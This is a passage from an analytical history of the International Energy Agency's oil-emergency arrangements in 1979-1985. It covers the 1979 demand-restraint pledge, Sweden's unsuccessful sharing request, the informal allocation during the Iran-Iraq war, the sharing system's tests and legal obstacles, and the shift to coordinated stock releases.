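In its telegram, the State Department explained why it wanted members to use less oil rather than take the easier course of relying on companies' stocks or letting prices rise until demand fell. It thought companies would not draw down their stocks by much, and that if they did, too little would remain for the next winter. It expected higher prices to bring inflation and probably a recession, and thought OPEC was likely to make them permanent.

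Washington expected resistance from Germany, which preferred to rely on higher prices, and from Japan, which feared having to cut supplies to its industry. Washington therefore proposed a common percentage and let each government choose its own measures.

The Governing Board met on 1-2 March and agreed to reduce members' demand on the world market by about 2 mb/d, or 5 percent of their consumption. It also asked oil companies to distribute oil fairly among consuming countries. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament that the programme provided for "firm, prompt and co-ordinated action" (Hansard, 1979).

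The Board stated that governments were expressing their "firm political determination" rather than making legally binding commitments, and each country was to treat the 5 percent as guidance. The Board also did not divide the 2 mb/d among the members. According to Scott, governments would not accept a legal commitment or national ceilings in March. Both ideas had also met sharp opposition in 1977, when members first set a joint goal for oil imports.

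Without national shares, it was hard to hold any government responsible for a failure. If a country that used 0.5 mb/d had ignored the agreement, the group's saving would have fallen by 0.025 mb/d, from 5 percent to about 4.94 percent, and the country would still have benefited from any fall in prices that the others achieved. Governments also measured their savings against the oil they had expected to use, so one whose forecast was too high could report a saving without much effort. In October the Board was still discussing how to measure performance.

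The members missed the target. GAO reports that, apart from the United States and a few others, they had cut their expected consumption by an average of only 2.6 percent by the end of 1979. The State Department objected that savings had reached 1.5 mb/d, or about 3.5 percent, in the fourth quarter. But one of its officials said in a March 1981 speech that the decision had not been effective. Even the smaller figure may overstate the agreement's effect, since rising prices would have reduced consumption anyway.

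The United States also weakened its own proposal by temporarily subsidising heating oil imports in 1979. GAO says this contradicted the US position in the IEA that members should import less.

### The May meeting and the disputed shortage

When ministers met in Paris on 21-22 May, they disagreed about who was failing to save oil. The Michigan Daily (1979) carried an Associated Press report on the first day. Guido Brunner, the energy commissioner of the European Economic Community, said that Americans used twice as much oil per person as Europeans and that the effort to cut imports had failed so far because the United States had not been able to act. James Schlesinger, the American energy secretary, replied that his country's consumption was well below the previous year's. He conceded that neither Congress nor the public was yet convinced there was a real problem.

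The ministers concluded that the shortfall of 2 mb/d was "still a reality" and saw no sign of improvement for 1980. They extended the March agreement into 1980 and promised to carry it out more strictly. Before the Strasbourg and Tokyo summits in the summer of 1979, a British government paper in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive still called it essential to carry out the 5 percent cut effectively in order to solve both the supply and the price problem.

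The IEA's staff had reason to doubt the size of the shortage. *A Crisis of Oil Information* (Donovan, 1981) drew on classified IEA documents and internal company memos. In a confidential analysis of 28 March, the Secretariat wrote that oil was flowing from the wells and reaching the consuming countries but appeared to be "sticking in the distribution system". By April, Iran was producing 4 mb/d again.

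Joachim Koenig, a former Exxon executive, coordinated emergency allocation at the agency and saw monthly data from the 33 largest oil companies. He concluded that companies had built up too much stock in the spring and early summer. The shortage had been less than 5 percent at its worst, compared with 8 percent in 1973-74, yet he thought Western countries had felt it just as severely. He called it a "crisis of information". Governments underestimated how quickly the industry could replace its heating oil, so from about 1 April they pressed companies to rebuild stocks, which helped push up prices and worsened the petrol shortage.

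Oil executives answered that this was hindsight, and that with Iran still in turmoil, a careful company would keep some oil back. That is a reasonable defence of each company, but it does not contradict Koenig's explanation of the shortage, because precautionary buying also takes oil off the market. Texaco had made Koenig's job harder by withholding its supply and demand forecasts until May, citing American antitrust law. The industry's representatives also walked out of an IEA meeting on 18 May, on their lawyers' advice, when the discussion turned to prices.

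The price of a barrel of oil rose from $12-13 in December 1978 to $30-37 in December 1980, according to GAO. In December 1979, with prices already at $25-30, ministers set a ceiling on each country's oil imports for the coming year, which they had refused to do in March. The American ceiling was 8.9 million barrels a day. Even then, Scott said, governments were not ready to make an explicit legal commitment, so they chose wording that left open whether the ceilings were legally binding.

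### Sweden asks for oil

Sweden depended heavily on the spot market, and its government controlled fuel prices. According to Donovan, this left oil companies with lower profit margins in Sweden than in other European countries. When spot prices soared in early 1979, Sweden's supplies fell quickly.

At the May meeting Sweden asked the other members to help cover a 17 percent shortfall, the Associated Press reported. The IEA's history says only that the shortfall exceeded 7 percent. If it was 17 percent, the selective trigger would have entitled Sweden to oil equal to 10 percent of its normal consumption. Sweden used 0.5 million barrels per day, so its entitlement would have been 50,000 barrels per day, or about an eighth of 1 percent of all members' consumption.

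Officials on the Governing Board considered the request immediately after the ministers' meeting. They found too little support for starting the system and asked the Secretariat to examine the case further and consult oil companies about whether sharing would be appropriate. Because the Secretariat had made no finding, Sweden needed a majority in its favour. With a finding, it would have needed only two other members to refrain from voting against it.

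The Secretariat attributed the shortage to special conditions:

- a severe winter
- a reduction in deliveries from the Soviet Union for technical reasons
- price controls
- technical problems.

In June the Executive Director named several large companies that had told the Swedish government they were willing to consider ways to help. According to the IEA's history, the causes of the shortage soon began to disappear, and there was "in the end no need to trigger the Sharing System".

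GAO reports more bluntly that the Secretariat determined there was no real oil emergency and that the situation would correct itself if Sweden took certain domestic actions, including raising its price ceilings.

According to company memos in Donovan's article, Koenig spent an hour and a half on 23 May on a conference call with Gulf, an American oil company. Gulf normally bought 8-10 percent of the oil products it needed for Sweden on the spot market in summer, but said it might not do so in 1979 if prices stayed where they were. One of its executives recorded that Sweden was among the company's worst performers in Europe. The Swedish government had just allowed a price increase of $25 a ton, which it believed put its prices in the middle of the European range. Gulf considered this too little and would not say on what terms it would take on new business in the country.

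On 12 June Koenig called Exxon, whose Swedish subsidiary had warned the government to expect less oil that month. He said the Executive Director was worried that Exxon was not cooperating. The Exxon executive replied that the company shared the burden equitably, but added that the head of the Swedish subsidiary might not take all the oil Exxon offered if he could not sell it profitably. In March another Exxon executive had told the US Senate that the company applied the same percentage cut everywhere and did not favour more profitable countries. Robert Wilson, a planning manager at Exxon, later told Donovan that the companies could pressure the Swedish government only by refusing supplies.

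Carl Tham, Sweden's energy minister at the time, gave a similar account. He said enough oil began to arrive after the government had raised prices several times. Shell had said it would sell its spot purchases elsewhere in Europe unless prices rose, and Sweden lost some cargoes. Tham said that when his government complained to the IEA, the agency answered that a country could always buy oil if it raised its prices.

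Tham had his own decisions to defend, but the companies' memos support him on the main point, so price controls are the best documented of the Secretariat's four causes. The cold winter was over by May, though it could have left Sweden with low stocks. The lost Soviet deliveries were a real loss of supply, and a technical cause did not make the missing oil easier to replace. "Technical problems" is too vague to check.

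The official account also omits that one cause of the shortage disappeared because Sweden gave the companies higher prices. It mentions only that the causes were disappearing, and it credits the companies with offering help. Donovan does not date each price rise, so it is impossible to tell how much Koenig's calls contributed. Neither company promised additional oil in the two calls he describes.

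### Whether price controls justified the refusal

The Secretariat's view has a good practical argument behind it. Sweden would have had to pay commercial prices for shared oil, and the companies complained that such prices were too high for the Swedish market. If officials had based the price on the spot market, a company delivering shared oil to Stockholm would have had to sell it under the same price ceiling and take the same loss, unless the government paid the difference. Other members could also reasonably ask why their drivers should give up oil so that Swedish drivers could pay less.

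The legal argument is much weaker, because the treaty does not make help conditional on free prices. GAO notes that the system did not infringe on governments' right to control their own prices. The United States still controlled the price of its domestic crude oil in May 1979 and did not begin phasing out those controls until 1 June. Lantzke's letter came a year after Sweden's request, and its exclusions do not name price controls, although "normal market forces" might cover cargoes that went to buyers who paid more.

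Sweden also had an economic reason to hesitate. Edward Krapels, an energy consultant in Washington, told Donovan that most of the struggles in 1979 were over "the marginal barrel", the last few percent of supply. Suppose a country buys 90 barrels under contract at $18 each and 10 on the spot market at $35 each. If the government lets the price of all 100 barrels rise to $35 to attract the spot oil, which costs $350 in total, consumers pay an extra $1,530 for the contract oil. The companies keep that $1,530 unless the government taxes it away.

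The advice was also awkward for the IEA, which was urging members not to sign deals at spot prices because bidding against each other raised the price for everyone. A small country can get more oil by outbidding its neighbours, but in the short run such bidding mostly raises the group's price rather than its supply. The advice did have the advantage that higher prices in Sweden would also have reduced Swedish demand, as the March agreement required.

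Price controls were therefore a good reason to doubt that sharing would solve Sweden's problem, but not to deny that Sweden qualified. Italy, whose shortage was worse than most of Europe's and lasted into 1980, heard the same argument. According to Donovan, when IEA officials asked Mobil to send Italy more oil, the answer was also about prices, which in Italy were well below the European average.

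### The war between Iraq and Iran

Iraq attacked Iran in September 1980. The IEA's history puts the lost oil supply at about 3 mb/d from Iraq and 1 mb/d from Iran. Penn State's course notes, *We're Going Down*, give the loss as 8 percent of world demand, which matches 4 mb/d out of the 52 mb/d that non-communist countries used in 1978.

But that is a gross figure. The Cato Institute's *Effects of Oil Shocks* puts the reduction in the world's supply at only 2.6 percent. Brookings' figures for early 1979 imply world production of about 68 mb/d, so a 2.6 percent reduction would be just under 1.8 mb/d, less than half of the gross loss. The comparison is rough because the estimates may cover different periods. Some other OPEC countries raised their output, and exports from Iraq and Iran later partly recovered.

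Members were also better placed than in 1979, with lower consumption and high stocks. On 1 October the Board agreed to urge companies and public buyers to avoid "abnormal purchases" on the spot market. Governments would ask companies to draw enough oil from stocks in the fourth quarter to balance supply and demand. Spot prices nevertheless rose by about a third within a few months, to around $40.

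In December ministers extended these measures into 1981. They asked buyers with plenty of stored oil to postpone purchases and in effect waived the 90-day reserve requirement. They also agreed to correct serious imbalances between countries, partly to keep any member from reaching the selective trigger. The IEA's history calls that trigger "relatively heavy and costly".

GAO describes the result as an informal sharing system. The Secretariat added up the oil that all members could expect, calculated each country's share in proportion to its past consumption, and compared that share with what the country was likely to receive. Suppose the members normally used 40 mb/d and expected 38 mb/d, or 95 percent. The table shows the calculation for a country that normally used 0.6 mb/d.

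| Country's own loss | Oil it expects | Gap under the informal system | Help under the selective trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 0.564 mb/d | 0.006 mb/d | None |
| 10 percent | 0.540 mb/d | 0.030 mb/d | 0.018 mb/d |

The informal method could therefore identify needs above or below 7 percent, but it gave the country in need no right to the oil. The Executive Director decided which gaps mattered, consulted governments and companies, and proposed solutions. He could consider changes in demand caused by the weather. This would have helped in 1979, when the Secretariat cited a severe winter as one of the special conditions behind Sweden's shortage.

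GAO warned Congress that this arrangement could supplant the selective trigger. American companies were reluctant to move oil under it because they had no antitrust protection unless the IEA had declared an emergency. The Department of Energy denied that members had agreed on any lasting system and called the December measures ad hoc. The arrangement lapsed after the first quarter of 1981, when supplies had improved, though the Board had reserved the right to use it again.

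Turkey was among the countries that had bought much of their oil from Iraq. It had low stocks, a closed pipeline and too little money. It reported its difficulties to the IEA, which began consultations and sought help for it. In January 1981 more oil arrived by pipeline before the agency had taken any conclusive action. Formal sharing might not have helped Turkey's finances much, since Turkey would have had to pay commercial prices for that oil too.

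The IEA's contribution to the stock draw of late 1980 is uncertain. In *Oil Supply and Price* (1982), quoted in the IEA's history, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave wrote that companies would probably have drawn down their stocks even if nobody had asked, because business was slack, storage was full and high interest rates made oil expensive to hold. They still gave governments some credit for ending the crisis, because governments had encouraged companies to use stocks, refrained from bidding against each other and shown they were ready to release the 90-day reserves.

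Their judgement is persuasive because the companies had behaved differently a year earlier. In 1979 stocks were low and companies filled their tanks despite the agency's appeals. In 1980 the appeals matched the companies' own interests, so their success is little evidence of what would have happened if the companies had wanted to keep their oil.

### Whether either trigger condition was met

According to the IEA's history, the loss for the group as a whole never approached 7 percent. Koenig's estimate for 1979 and the net figures for 1980 support this. GAO's report that members' oil consumption fell by about 7.5 percent in 1980 does not show that the trigger was met, because the trigger depends on the oil members receive, including what they put into storage, and their stocks were high that year. The four-quarter base period would also have moved forward as consumption fell. There is no good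 evidence that the Secretariat should have made a finding under the general trigger.

The IEA's history is not quite consistent about whether the threshold for the selective trigger was met. In one passage it says that temporary shortages in individual countries "might" have reached it. Elsewhere it states as fact that Sweden's shortfall exceeded 7 percent, and that the Secretariat's March 1979 assessment showed losses above that level for some members. If the assessment did show such losses, officials had grounds for a finding more than two months before Sweden asked for one.

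The Secretariat's best defence is that its data were, in GAO's judgment, too unreliable for anyone to be sure of a 7 percent shortage. That could excuse hesitation over a country slightly above the threshold, but Sweden reported a shortfall 10 percentage points above it. The special conditions the Secretariat listed could explain why Sweden was short of oil, but they did not show that it had lost less than 7 percent.

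## What sharing would have required of governments and companies

Allocating oil to Sweden would have required companies to divert tankers and governments to explain to their drivers why the oil was going there. Neither had to happen, because Sweden's request ended without a finding. The Secretariat could calculate how much oil each country was due, but it owned none, so every barrel would have had to come from a company that would otherwise have sold it to someone else.

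### Who gives up the oil

Suppose again that the members normally use 40 mb/d and lose 4 mb/d, so that restraint covers 2.8 mb/d of the loss and reserves cover the other 1.2 mb/d. Country A normally uses 10 mb/d, all of it imported, and holds 35 percent of the group's reserve commitment. Its supply right is 8.88 mb/d, which is its permitted consumption of 9.3 mb/d minus a reserve draw of 0.42 mb/d. If only 8 mb/d reaches it, it can claim 0.88 mb/d from other members.

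Members' supply rights add up to the oil they have between them, so if A is 0.88 mb/d short of its right, the other members together must be 0.88 mb/d over theirs. Suppose there are two others, B and C. B produces about half the oil it uses and holds 30 percent of the reserve commitment, while C imports most of its oil and holds 35 percent.

| mb/d | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10.00 | 17.00 | 13.00 |
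| Production and imports in the crisis | 8.00 | 16.20 | 11.80 |
| Own loss | 2.00 (20%) | 0.80 (4.7%) | 1.20 (9.2%) |
| Permitted consumption | 9.30 | 15.81 | 12.09 |
| Reserve draw | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Supply right | 8.88 | 15.45 | 11.67 |
| Result | Receives 0.88 | Gives up 0.75 | Gives up 0.13 |

B could have covered its whole loss of 0.8 mb/d from its reserves without asking anyone to drive less. Under the sharing system, it would have to cut consumption by 1.19 mb/d and draw another 0.36 mb/d from storage, and its government would have to tell voters that almost half of this effort was for people in another country. C's government would have to tell voters something even stranger, that their country has lost more than 9 percent of its oil and must still give some away because A has lost more.

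A minister could defend this as insurance, since B might be the target of the next embargo. But under the treaty, the decision was no longer the minister's to make. Scott writes in the IEA's history that each member had in effect surrendered its right to decide alone how much oil it would use.

The United States was the member most like B. GAO concluded in 1981 that the country would have to give up oil in most disruptions, though it would receive oil if it were the target of an embargo. The State Department disputed this for some cases. The United States had also promised to sell oil to Israel, which was not a member, under the same formula if the general trigger applied. In 1984 the Energy Secretary told Congress that the country was unlikely to owe any oil, but GAO found that, according to another administration analysis, it could owe oil in many cases. An administration that expected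 to owe no oil had little reason to prepare voters for giving it up.

### How the oil would have moved

In an emergency, the IEA's Executive Director would become the allocation coordinator. A team in Paris, made up of Secretariat staff and supply experts on loan from oil companies, would work through the imbalances month by month. The agency's manual provides for three types of company action, which could all go on at once:

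- **Voluntary rerouting.** The agency tells companies which countries are owed oil and which owe it, and each company changes its own deliveries without waiting for a request. A company that supplies both A and B might simply send more to A.
- **Matched offers.** If gaps remain, the agency asks companies to offer oil or to say what they could take. Some bring a finished deal between a seller and a buyer. Otherwise the industry experts look for a match, and the coordinator has to approve it before the companies carry it out.
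- **Government orders.** If the offers fall short, the agency's standing group on emergencies considers why companies have declined and consults the governments concerned. If it still sees no other way, those governments must order companies to deliver the oil.

The treaty binds only governments, so orders to companies have to go through them. Each government therefore needs a law that lets it order companies to deliver oil and a way to decide how much each company should give up.

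Companies worried more about their competitors than about the agency. If one company in B volunteers the whole 0.75 mb/d and its rival volunteers nothing, the rival can take the first company's customers. According to GAO, every member except the United States had, or was setting up, a programme to spread the burden among its companies. The United States lost its mechanism for this in 1981, when it abolished controls on oil prices and distribution.

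In 1984 GAO asked 17 American companies whether they would volunteer oil, and 15 replied. Seven, with about 55 percent of the group's crude imports, said they would not or probably would not unless the government took some new step. Six, with about 35 percent, said they would or probably would. Several companies had a reason to sound reluctant, because they hoped for guaranteed access to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the American government's emergency oil. But 11 of the 15 opposed a programme to allocate oil within the country, so they weren't asking for a return to controls.

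Before the survey that year, the Energy Secretary had assured Congress that companies would rather volunteer oil than wait for an order, and that they could replace any oil they gave up by bidding for oil from the Reserve or buying on the open market. GAO was not convinced, because the government had not promised to sell oil from the Reserve at the right time and a company that volunteered its own might then be outbid.

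The threat of an order was also weaker than it looked. American law required supply orders to serve, as far as practicable, a long list of aims, including fair prices in every region and enough crude for refineries to run at full capacity. The Energy Department's rules barred orders that were inequitable or unduly burdensome. A company told to send its oil abroad could have challenged the order on almost any of these grounds.

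### The price of shared oil

The treaty bases the price on comparable commercial deals but does not define which deals are comparable. In 1975 the agency adopted stricter guidance that, as far as possible, an emergency should not raise prices and nobody should make abnormal profits or losses. Companies should also charge outside buyers much the same as they charge their own affiliates, and the price should follow long-term contracts rather than the spot market.

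According to the oil industry, long-term prices disappeared during the Iranian crisis and buyers could find oil only at spot prices. The industry's advisory board asked the agency to drop its preference for contract prices. The United States agreed, but some other members feared that spot pricing would push up the price of crude. The Governing Board gave way in December 1983 and removed the rules against spot prices and abnormal profits. In October 1994 it shortened the guidance again. Buyer and seller would negotiate a price in line with comparable deals, and governments would remain free to set their own price policies.

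Suppose contract oil costs $20 a barrel and spot oil $35. At the contract price, A pays $17.6 million a day for its 0.88 mb/d, and the companies forgo $13.2 million a day they could have earned by selling it elsewhere. Few would volunteer, so governments would have to issue orders. At the spot price, A pays $30.8 million a day, and the companies lose nothing by supplying it. The 1983 change therefore made the oil more likely to move, but it removed A's protection against the spot price.

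If A's importers can pay $35 and find a willing seller, they may not need a treaty to get the oil. But an exporter may refuse to sell to A, and GAO notes that sellers offered little or no spot oil at times in 1979 and early in the war between Iraq and Iran. The sharing system gives A a claim to a quantity of oil, backed by government orders. It also makes B cut its consumption. Otherwise, B might try to buy back its missing 0.8 mb/d and bid against A, which would raise the price for both. That second benefit comes from demand restraint, though, and members could agree on restraint without moving any oil between countries.

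A right to buy oil at $35 a barrel is of little use to a country that cannot pay, or to one that won't let its importers recover the cost, as Sweden found in 1979. The IEA found that 18 of its 21 members used price controls throughout 1978-82. Eight of these had no supply difficulties and seven had some, but only three had serious trouble, or expected it, because importers could not pass on the cost of spot oil. Most European governments raised their price ceilings soon after world prices rose, so controls were an obstacle mainly where a government refused to do so.

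The Secretariat worried that a country that refused expensive oil would keep its claim, which could carry over from month to month. After 90 days, A's unused claim would be about 79 million barrels. The Secretariat suggested that the Executive Director mediate and that arbitrators then decide on a fair price. If the country still refused to pay, its claim would lapse. Members had not adopted this proposal by 1985. GAO thought the problem might not arise in practice, because in a severe shortage a country might want the oil more than it minded the price.

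### Antitrust law and the arbitration centre

Antitrust laws forbid competitors from fixing prices or dividing up a market. Under the sharing system, rival companies would have pooled confidential data and worked out together who should deliver oil where. In the United States, private parties could sue companies that broke these laws for three times the damages. According to the IEA's history, company representatives delayed some early preparations until their governments had dealt with this risk.

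In the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, Congress gave oil companies a defence against antitrust claims. A company had to show that its action fell within a plan the Attorney General had approved. The defence then held unless the other side proved that the company had meant to injure competition. The act also protected companies against claims for breach of contract, for instance from a customer whose cargo had gone to another country.

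In return, companies had to give officials notice of their advisory meetings, keep to a published agenda and let government monitors attend. During the agency's 1983 test of the system, four American observers and a court reporter might sit in on a daily managers' meeting to watch one or two American members. The observers wanted to record what people said, so they asked the experts matching offers to limit side conversations. The industry team complained that managers became reluctant to call short, impromptu meetings.

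The defence also had an expiry date. As the June 1985 deadline approached, American companies said they would not take part voluntarily without the defence. Congress had to renew it again during the Gulf crisis of 1990-91 and did so before it expired. The approved plan still dated from 1976, though by 1985 the Energy Department had spent six years working on a replacement. Companies had steadier protection in Europe, where the European Commission reassured them by letter in 1976, granted a ten-year exemption in 1983 and extended it for another ten years in 1994.

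GAO preferred to keep the monitoring so that officials could watch companies divide up the oil. In 1973 companies had done this with no government directly involved.

In 1977 the companies also proposed an arbitration centre, modelled on the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. They wanted it to hear claims against governments, but governments would not accept liability. The Dispute Settlement Centre that the Governing Board set up in July 1980 could hear only disputes between the buyer and seller of shared oil, and only if both had agreed in writing. It could not set a price if they failed to agree on one, and GAO thought it might take six months or longer to resolve a dispute over contract terms.

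The centre had heard no cases by 1994 because its powers applied only while the sharing system was in force. The lack of cases therefore does not show whether companies would have used it.

### The audits and the tests

The agency ran a limited test of the sharing system in 1976 and fuller ones in 1978, 1980, 1983 and 1985. Participants sent in figures, calculated each country's rights and made mock offers, but no oil moved.

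The 1981 audit of American participation in the agency identified three weaknesses in the sharing system: errors in the data, no full mechanism for settling price disputes, and a misleading picture of members' reserves. The Energy Department replied that the 1980 test had shown that the system worked, but this is hard to reconcile with its own assessment of that test. Oil had disappeared from the simulated trade flows, and the department had concluded that the data system could not function in that state. It had also concluded that if officials balanced the figures arbitrarily, the resulting controversy could make sharing break down.

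Four years later, two members of Congress asked GAO to find out what had changed. The main improvement was the new price rule. Other IEA members also had more confidence in the United States after it announced in February 1984 that it would normally use its Reserve early in a severe crisis. Price disputes, the division of the burden among American companies and the quality of the data remained unresolved.

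The 1983 test is the best evidence that sharing could have worked. Voluntary rerouting removed half of the imbalances between countries, and matched offers removed almost all of the rest. But ten of the 14 American companies that made offers had either told officials beforehand that they would need a programme to spread the burden or assumed during the test that one existed. Those ten made 88 percent of the net offers from the American companies that reported to the agency. No such programme existed, and the Energy Secretary told Congress a few months after the test that the country did not need one.

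In the same test, exporters' figures often did not match those of the countries they had supplied. The gaps came to only about 1 percent of all members' supply, but as much as 5 percent for some countries. If B had 5 percent (0.81 mb/d) less oil than its figures showed, it would be owed 0.06 mb/d instead of owing 0.75 mb/d. Some gaps arose without any error, because a cargo at sea at the end of the month could appear in one country's figures and not yet in the other's. Others came from double counting or different ways of converting types of oil into a standard unit.

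GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the Fifth Allocation System Test* (1987) reports that nearly all participants considered the exercise a success. In the autumn of 1985 the IEA reallocated more oil than in any earlier test, and more than a real emergency might require. But the test used historical supply figures, and it did not require companies to negotiate prices or governments to practise issuing orders. American officials also made their companies "volunteer" so much oil that the IEA had to return much of it. Some companies offered oil that the intended recipient could not use, and large gaps in the data remained. The test trained people in the procedures but left out the steps that companies and governments were most likely to resist.

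The United States had asked for this narrow design. It argued that no exercise could reproduce how people behave when prices soar. GAO agreed this would be difficult but thought the government could have tested a system for supply orders, its fallback if offers ran short. It could also have included the larger companies that did not report to the agency. Non-reporting companies accounted for about half of American oil production and 45 percent of imports.

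The overstatement of reserves lasted longest. The allocation formula assumes that A can draw 0.42 mb/d from storage, but members were allowed to count as reserves oil that companies needed to keep pipelines and refineries running. GAO's *Effectiveness of Members' Oil Stocks and Demand Restraint Measures* (1989) estimated that in January 1987 members had enough usable oil set aside for emergencies to replace 76 days of net imports, compared with the required 90, and that two countries had none. The United States had proposed in October 1986 that every member hold 90 days of such oil, but few members supported this, partly because of the cost.

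### Whether the difficulties explain the disuse

The audits are good evidence that sharing would have been hard to run, but the evidence that governments avoided it for that reason is weaker. The group's loss never reached 7 percent in these years, so no government had to choose between starting general sharing and admitting that the system was not ready. In Sweden's case the data were poor, but the Secretariat's stated reasons concerned Sweden's situation, not the agency's ability to carry out an allocation.

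The most direct evidence comes from American officials, who told GAO that they would welcome better ways of handling smaller disruptions. They considered sharing complicated to operate, and better alternatives could make it less necessary. Sharing was also a last resort under US policy, and in June 1981 the Energy Secretary had told the other members that the market and oil stocks should come first. According to GAO, a memorandum to the Deputy Secretary of Energy about planning the 1985 test listed among officials' aims avoiding controversy that could threaten this free-market policy or a recent agreement on stocks.

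Some of the difficulties may have lasted because governments did not expect to use the system. After the agency pointed out gaps in the American data during the 1983 test, the Energy Department did not tell the companies concerned, so nobody corrected the data. Finding the cause of a gap could mean checking individual cargoes, which is tedious but possible. A government that expected to send or receive oil based on those figures would have had more reason to check.

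The difficulties of running the sharing system may not have been the main obstacle to using it, because the United States seems to have wanted an alternative even as sharing became easier to run. In December 1983 it got the price rule it wanted, and that year's test had almost balanced supplies between countries. Seven months later, at American urging, the members adopted a procedure for coordinated stock releases. The timing is weak evidence, because the data were still unreliable and the new procedure also covered losses too small to start the sharing system.

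## Coordinated stock release as the alternative

Once the Secretariat made a finding under the sharing system, oil would start to move between countries unless governments voted to stop it. The procedure that members adopted in the early 1980s specifies who must meet and what they must discuss, but members release no oil until governments agree on a response to the particular crisis. All the joint stock releases since then have been discretionary in this sense.

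### The decisions of 1981 and 1984

The crisis of 1979-81 had shown that a loss well below 7 percent could do serious economic damage. Officials called this problem the "mini-crisis", the "creeping crisis" and the "Italian Proposal", among other names. Lantzke and representatives of all the members began to work on it in February 1981, and on 10 December the Governing Board adopted the Decision on Preparation for Future Supply Disruptions. According to the IEA's history, the Board wanted any government action to be "light-handed and flexible".

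The Executive Director starts the process by speaking to the chairmen of the agency's groups on emergencies and the oil market, then to governments. The Board must meet promptly and decide what action, if any, would avoid serious economic damage. It can choose from measures that members had used before, such as discouraging panic buying on the spot market, restricting consumption, switching to other fuels and drawing on stocks. None of these is compulsory, and each government decides, under its own laws, how to carry out what the Board agrees.

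GAO (1993), summarizing its earlier work, reports that in 1982 the US government was wary of planning much further and preferred to react to each small disruption as it came and to rely on the market. IEA officials wanted to plan a joint response in advance, and many energy consultants, other IEA members and people in the American oil industry agreed with them.

The next decision gave something to both sides. On 11 July 1984 the Board adopted the Decision on Stocks and Supply Disruptions, which created the Coordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM). It plans the procedure in advance but leaves the response open:

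1. The chairman of the Governing Board determines that the world has lost a significant net amount of oil, or is about to. The chairman allows for spare capacity elsewhere, but there is no percentage to apply.
2. The Board must meet promptly. It has to consider the cause, size and likely duration of the loss, the state of the oil market and the world economy, the effects on particular countries and the stocks available.
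3. Countries that are willing to make a meaningful contribution from their stocks consult each other. They work out how much oil would be enough, how much each could supply and for how long.
4. The Board takes their plans into account and decides on the overall response.

Every member must then help balance supply and demand. Some can draw on stocks while others cut consumption, and the volumes remain a matter of "national decision". The duty is also easy to meet on paper, because the decision lists "allowing market mechanisms to operate" among the ways to reduce consumption. A government that only let petrol prices rise could argue that it had complied.

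The agency has since made the procedure more definite. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, the Secretariat assesses the disruption, asks producers about their spare capacity and may recommend a release, all within a couple of days. In 1984 members left each country's contribution to negotiation, but it is now proportional to the country's share of members' oil consumption. A country that uses 5 percent of that oil would supply 3 million barrels of a 60-million-barrel release.

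Members tested CERM in early 1988. Officials worked through the legal, administrative and logistical steps of a release, but didn't simulate the consultation between governments that determines whether any oil is released. Scott explains that they left it out because it would depend on conditions at the time.

### Why stocks appealed

In 1984 the Secretariat made the economic case for stocks in a paper that the IEA's history quotes at length. Releasing stored oil adds to supply at once, which limits the price rise. Buyers who expect the oil have less reason to panic. Importing countries have already paid for it, whereas cutting consumption imposes new costs during a crisis.

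A stock release can have a large effect on the price. In the earlier invented example, a net loss of 3 percent raised the price from $50 to about $80 a barrel. If the world normally uses 80 mb/d, a government release of 1.2 mb/d replaces half of the loss, and the price rises only to about $65. The members then pay about $2.6 billion a day for 39.4 mb/d, instead of $3.1 billion for 38.8 mb/d.

A coordinated stock release also doesn't require any member to surrender cargoes to another. Clayton (2012), in *Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release*, found that all 30.6 million barrels the United States sold during the Libyan civil war stayed in the country. American refiners bought the oil and needed fewer imports, so West African cargoes that would normally have crossed the Atlantic could go to Europe to replace the missing Libyan oil. Keeping the oil in the country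 suited the Department of Energy, whose officials had argued, according to GAO, that no oil from the Reserve would ever leave the United States in an emergency.

American officials had other reasons to favour using stocks. GAO told Congress in March 1984 that officials saw early use of the Reserve as a partial substitute for restraining demand and a possible way to meet US obligations to other IEA members. They also thought it would reduce the need for a programme to spread the burden among oil companies. Early use might therefore spare the administration much of what it disliked about the sharing system.

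A release has drawbacks. Unlike allocation, it doesn't guarantee oil to a country whose suppliers refuse to sell to it. Governments have already paid for the oil they release, but they usually want to refill their reserves, which is a further cost. Clayton points out that traders know this and may bid up the price of oil for later delivery. Traders may also take a release as a sign that governments doubt that producers have much spare capacity.

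### The free-rider problem

Hogan (1983), in *Oil Stockpiling: Help Thy Neighbor*, called a large inventory of oil the most effective emergency tool that importing nations could create, "Saudi benevolence apart". But a country that releases oil lowers the price for everyone, including countries that have stored nothing. This creates a free-rider problem, because countries are tempted to let others store and release the oil.

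In the invented market above, releasing 0.08 mb/d lowers the price by about $1 a barrel. A country that uses 2 mb/d would save about $2 million a day by releasing that amount, and all other buyers together would save about $76 million. Suppose storing and replacing the oil costs the country $3 million a day more than it earns from the sale. It then loses $1 million a day by acting alone, even though its release saves buyers as a whole far more than $3 million. If every country reasons this way, there will be too little oil in storage when a crisis comes.

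Stockholding in the first years was consistent with free riding. According to GAO, only five of the 20 members were building government-owned reserves in 1979. The United States planned a disproportionately large reserve of a billion barrels, while the next largest, those of Germany and Japan, were much smaller relative to the size of those countries. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1989) found that three of the 18 net importers were below the 90-day requirement in January 1988. Free riding isn't the only possible explanation, since storage is expensive and some countries had little money or space for it.

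The reserve requirement and the rule that every member must contribute only partly solve the problem. A member with small stocks can offer to save oil instead, but savings are harder to verify than a sale from a government tank, as the disputes of 1979 showed. Non-members are under no obligation. Before the 2011 release, IEA officials contacted China, which was filling its own reserve and could have absorbed much of the oil. Chinese officials publicly supported the release, but Clayton could not establish whether they bought any less. Saudi Arabia could have cancelled out a release by pumping less.

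### The lost fail-safe

Scott concedes in the IEA's history that CERM "in effect requires a political decision" and so lacks the sharing system's "fail-safe" activation. If governments can't agree on a response, there is no joint release.

He replies that all members have committed themselves to act under CERM, and that the sharing system, with its fail-safe, remains available for the worst disruptions. The first reply is weak because the commitment has no effect until the Board has decided on a response, and because a government can satisfy it with very little effort. The second was stronger in 1984 than a decade later.

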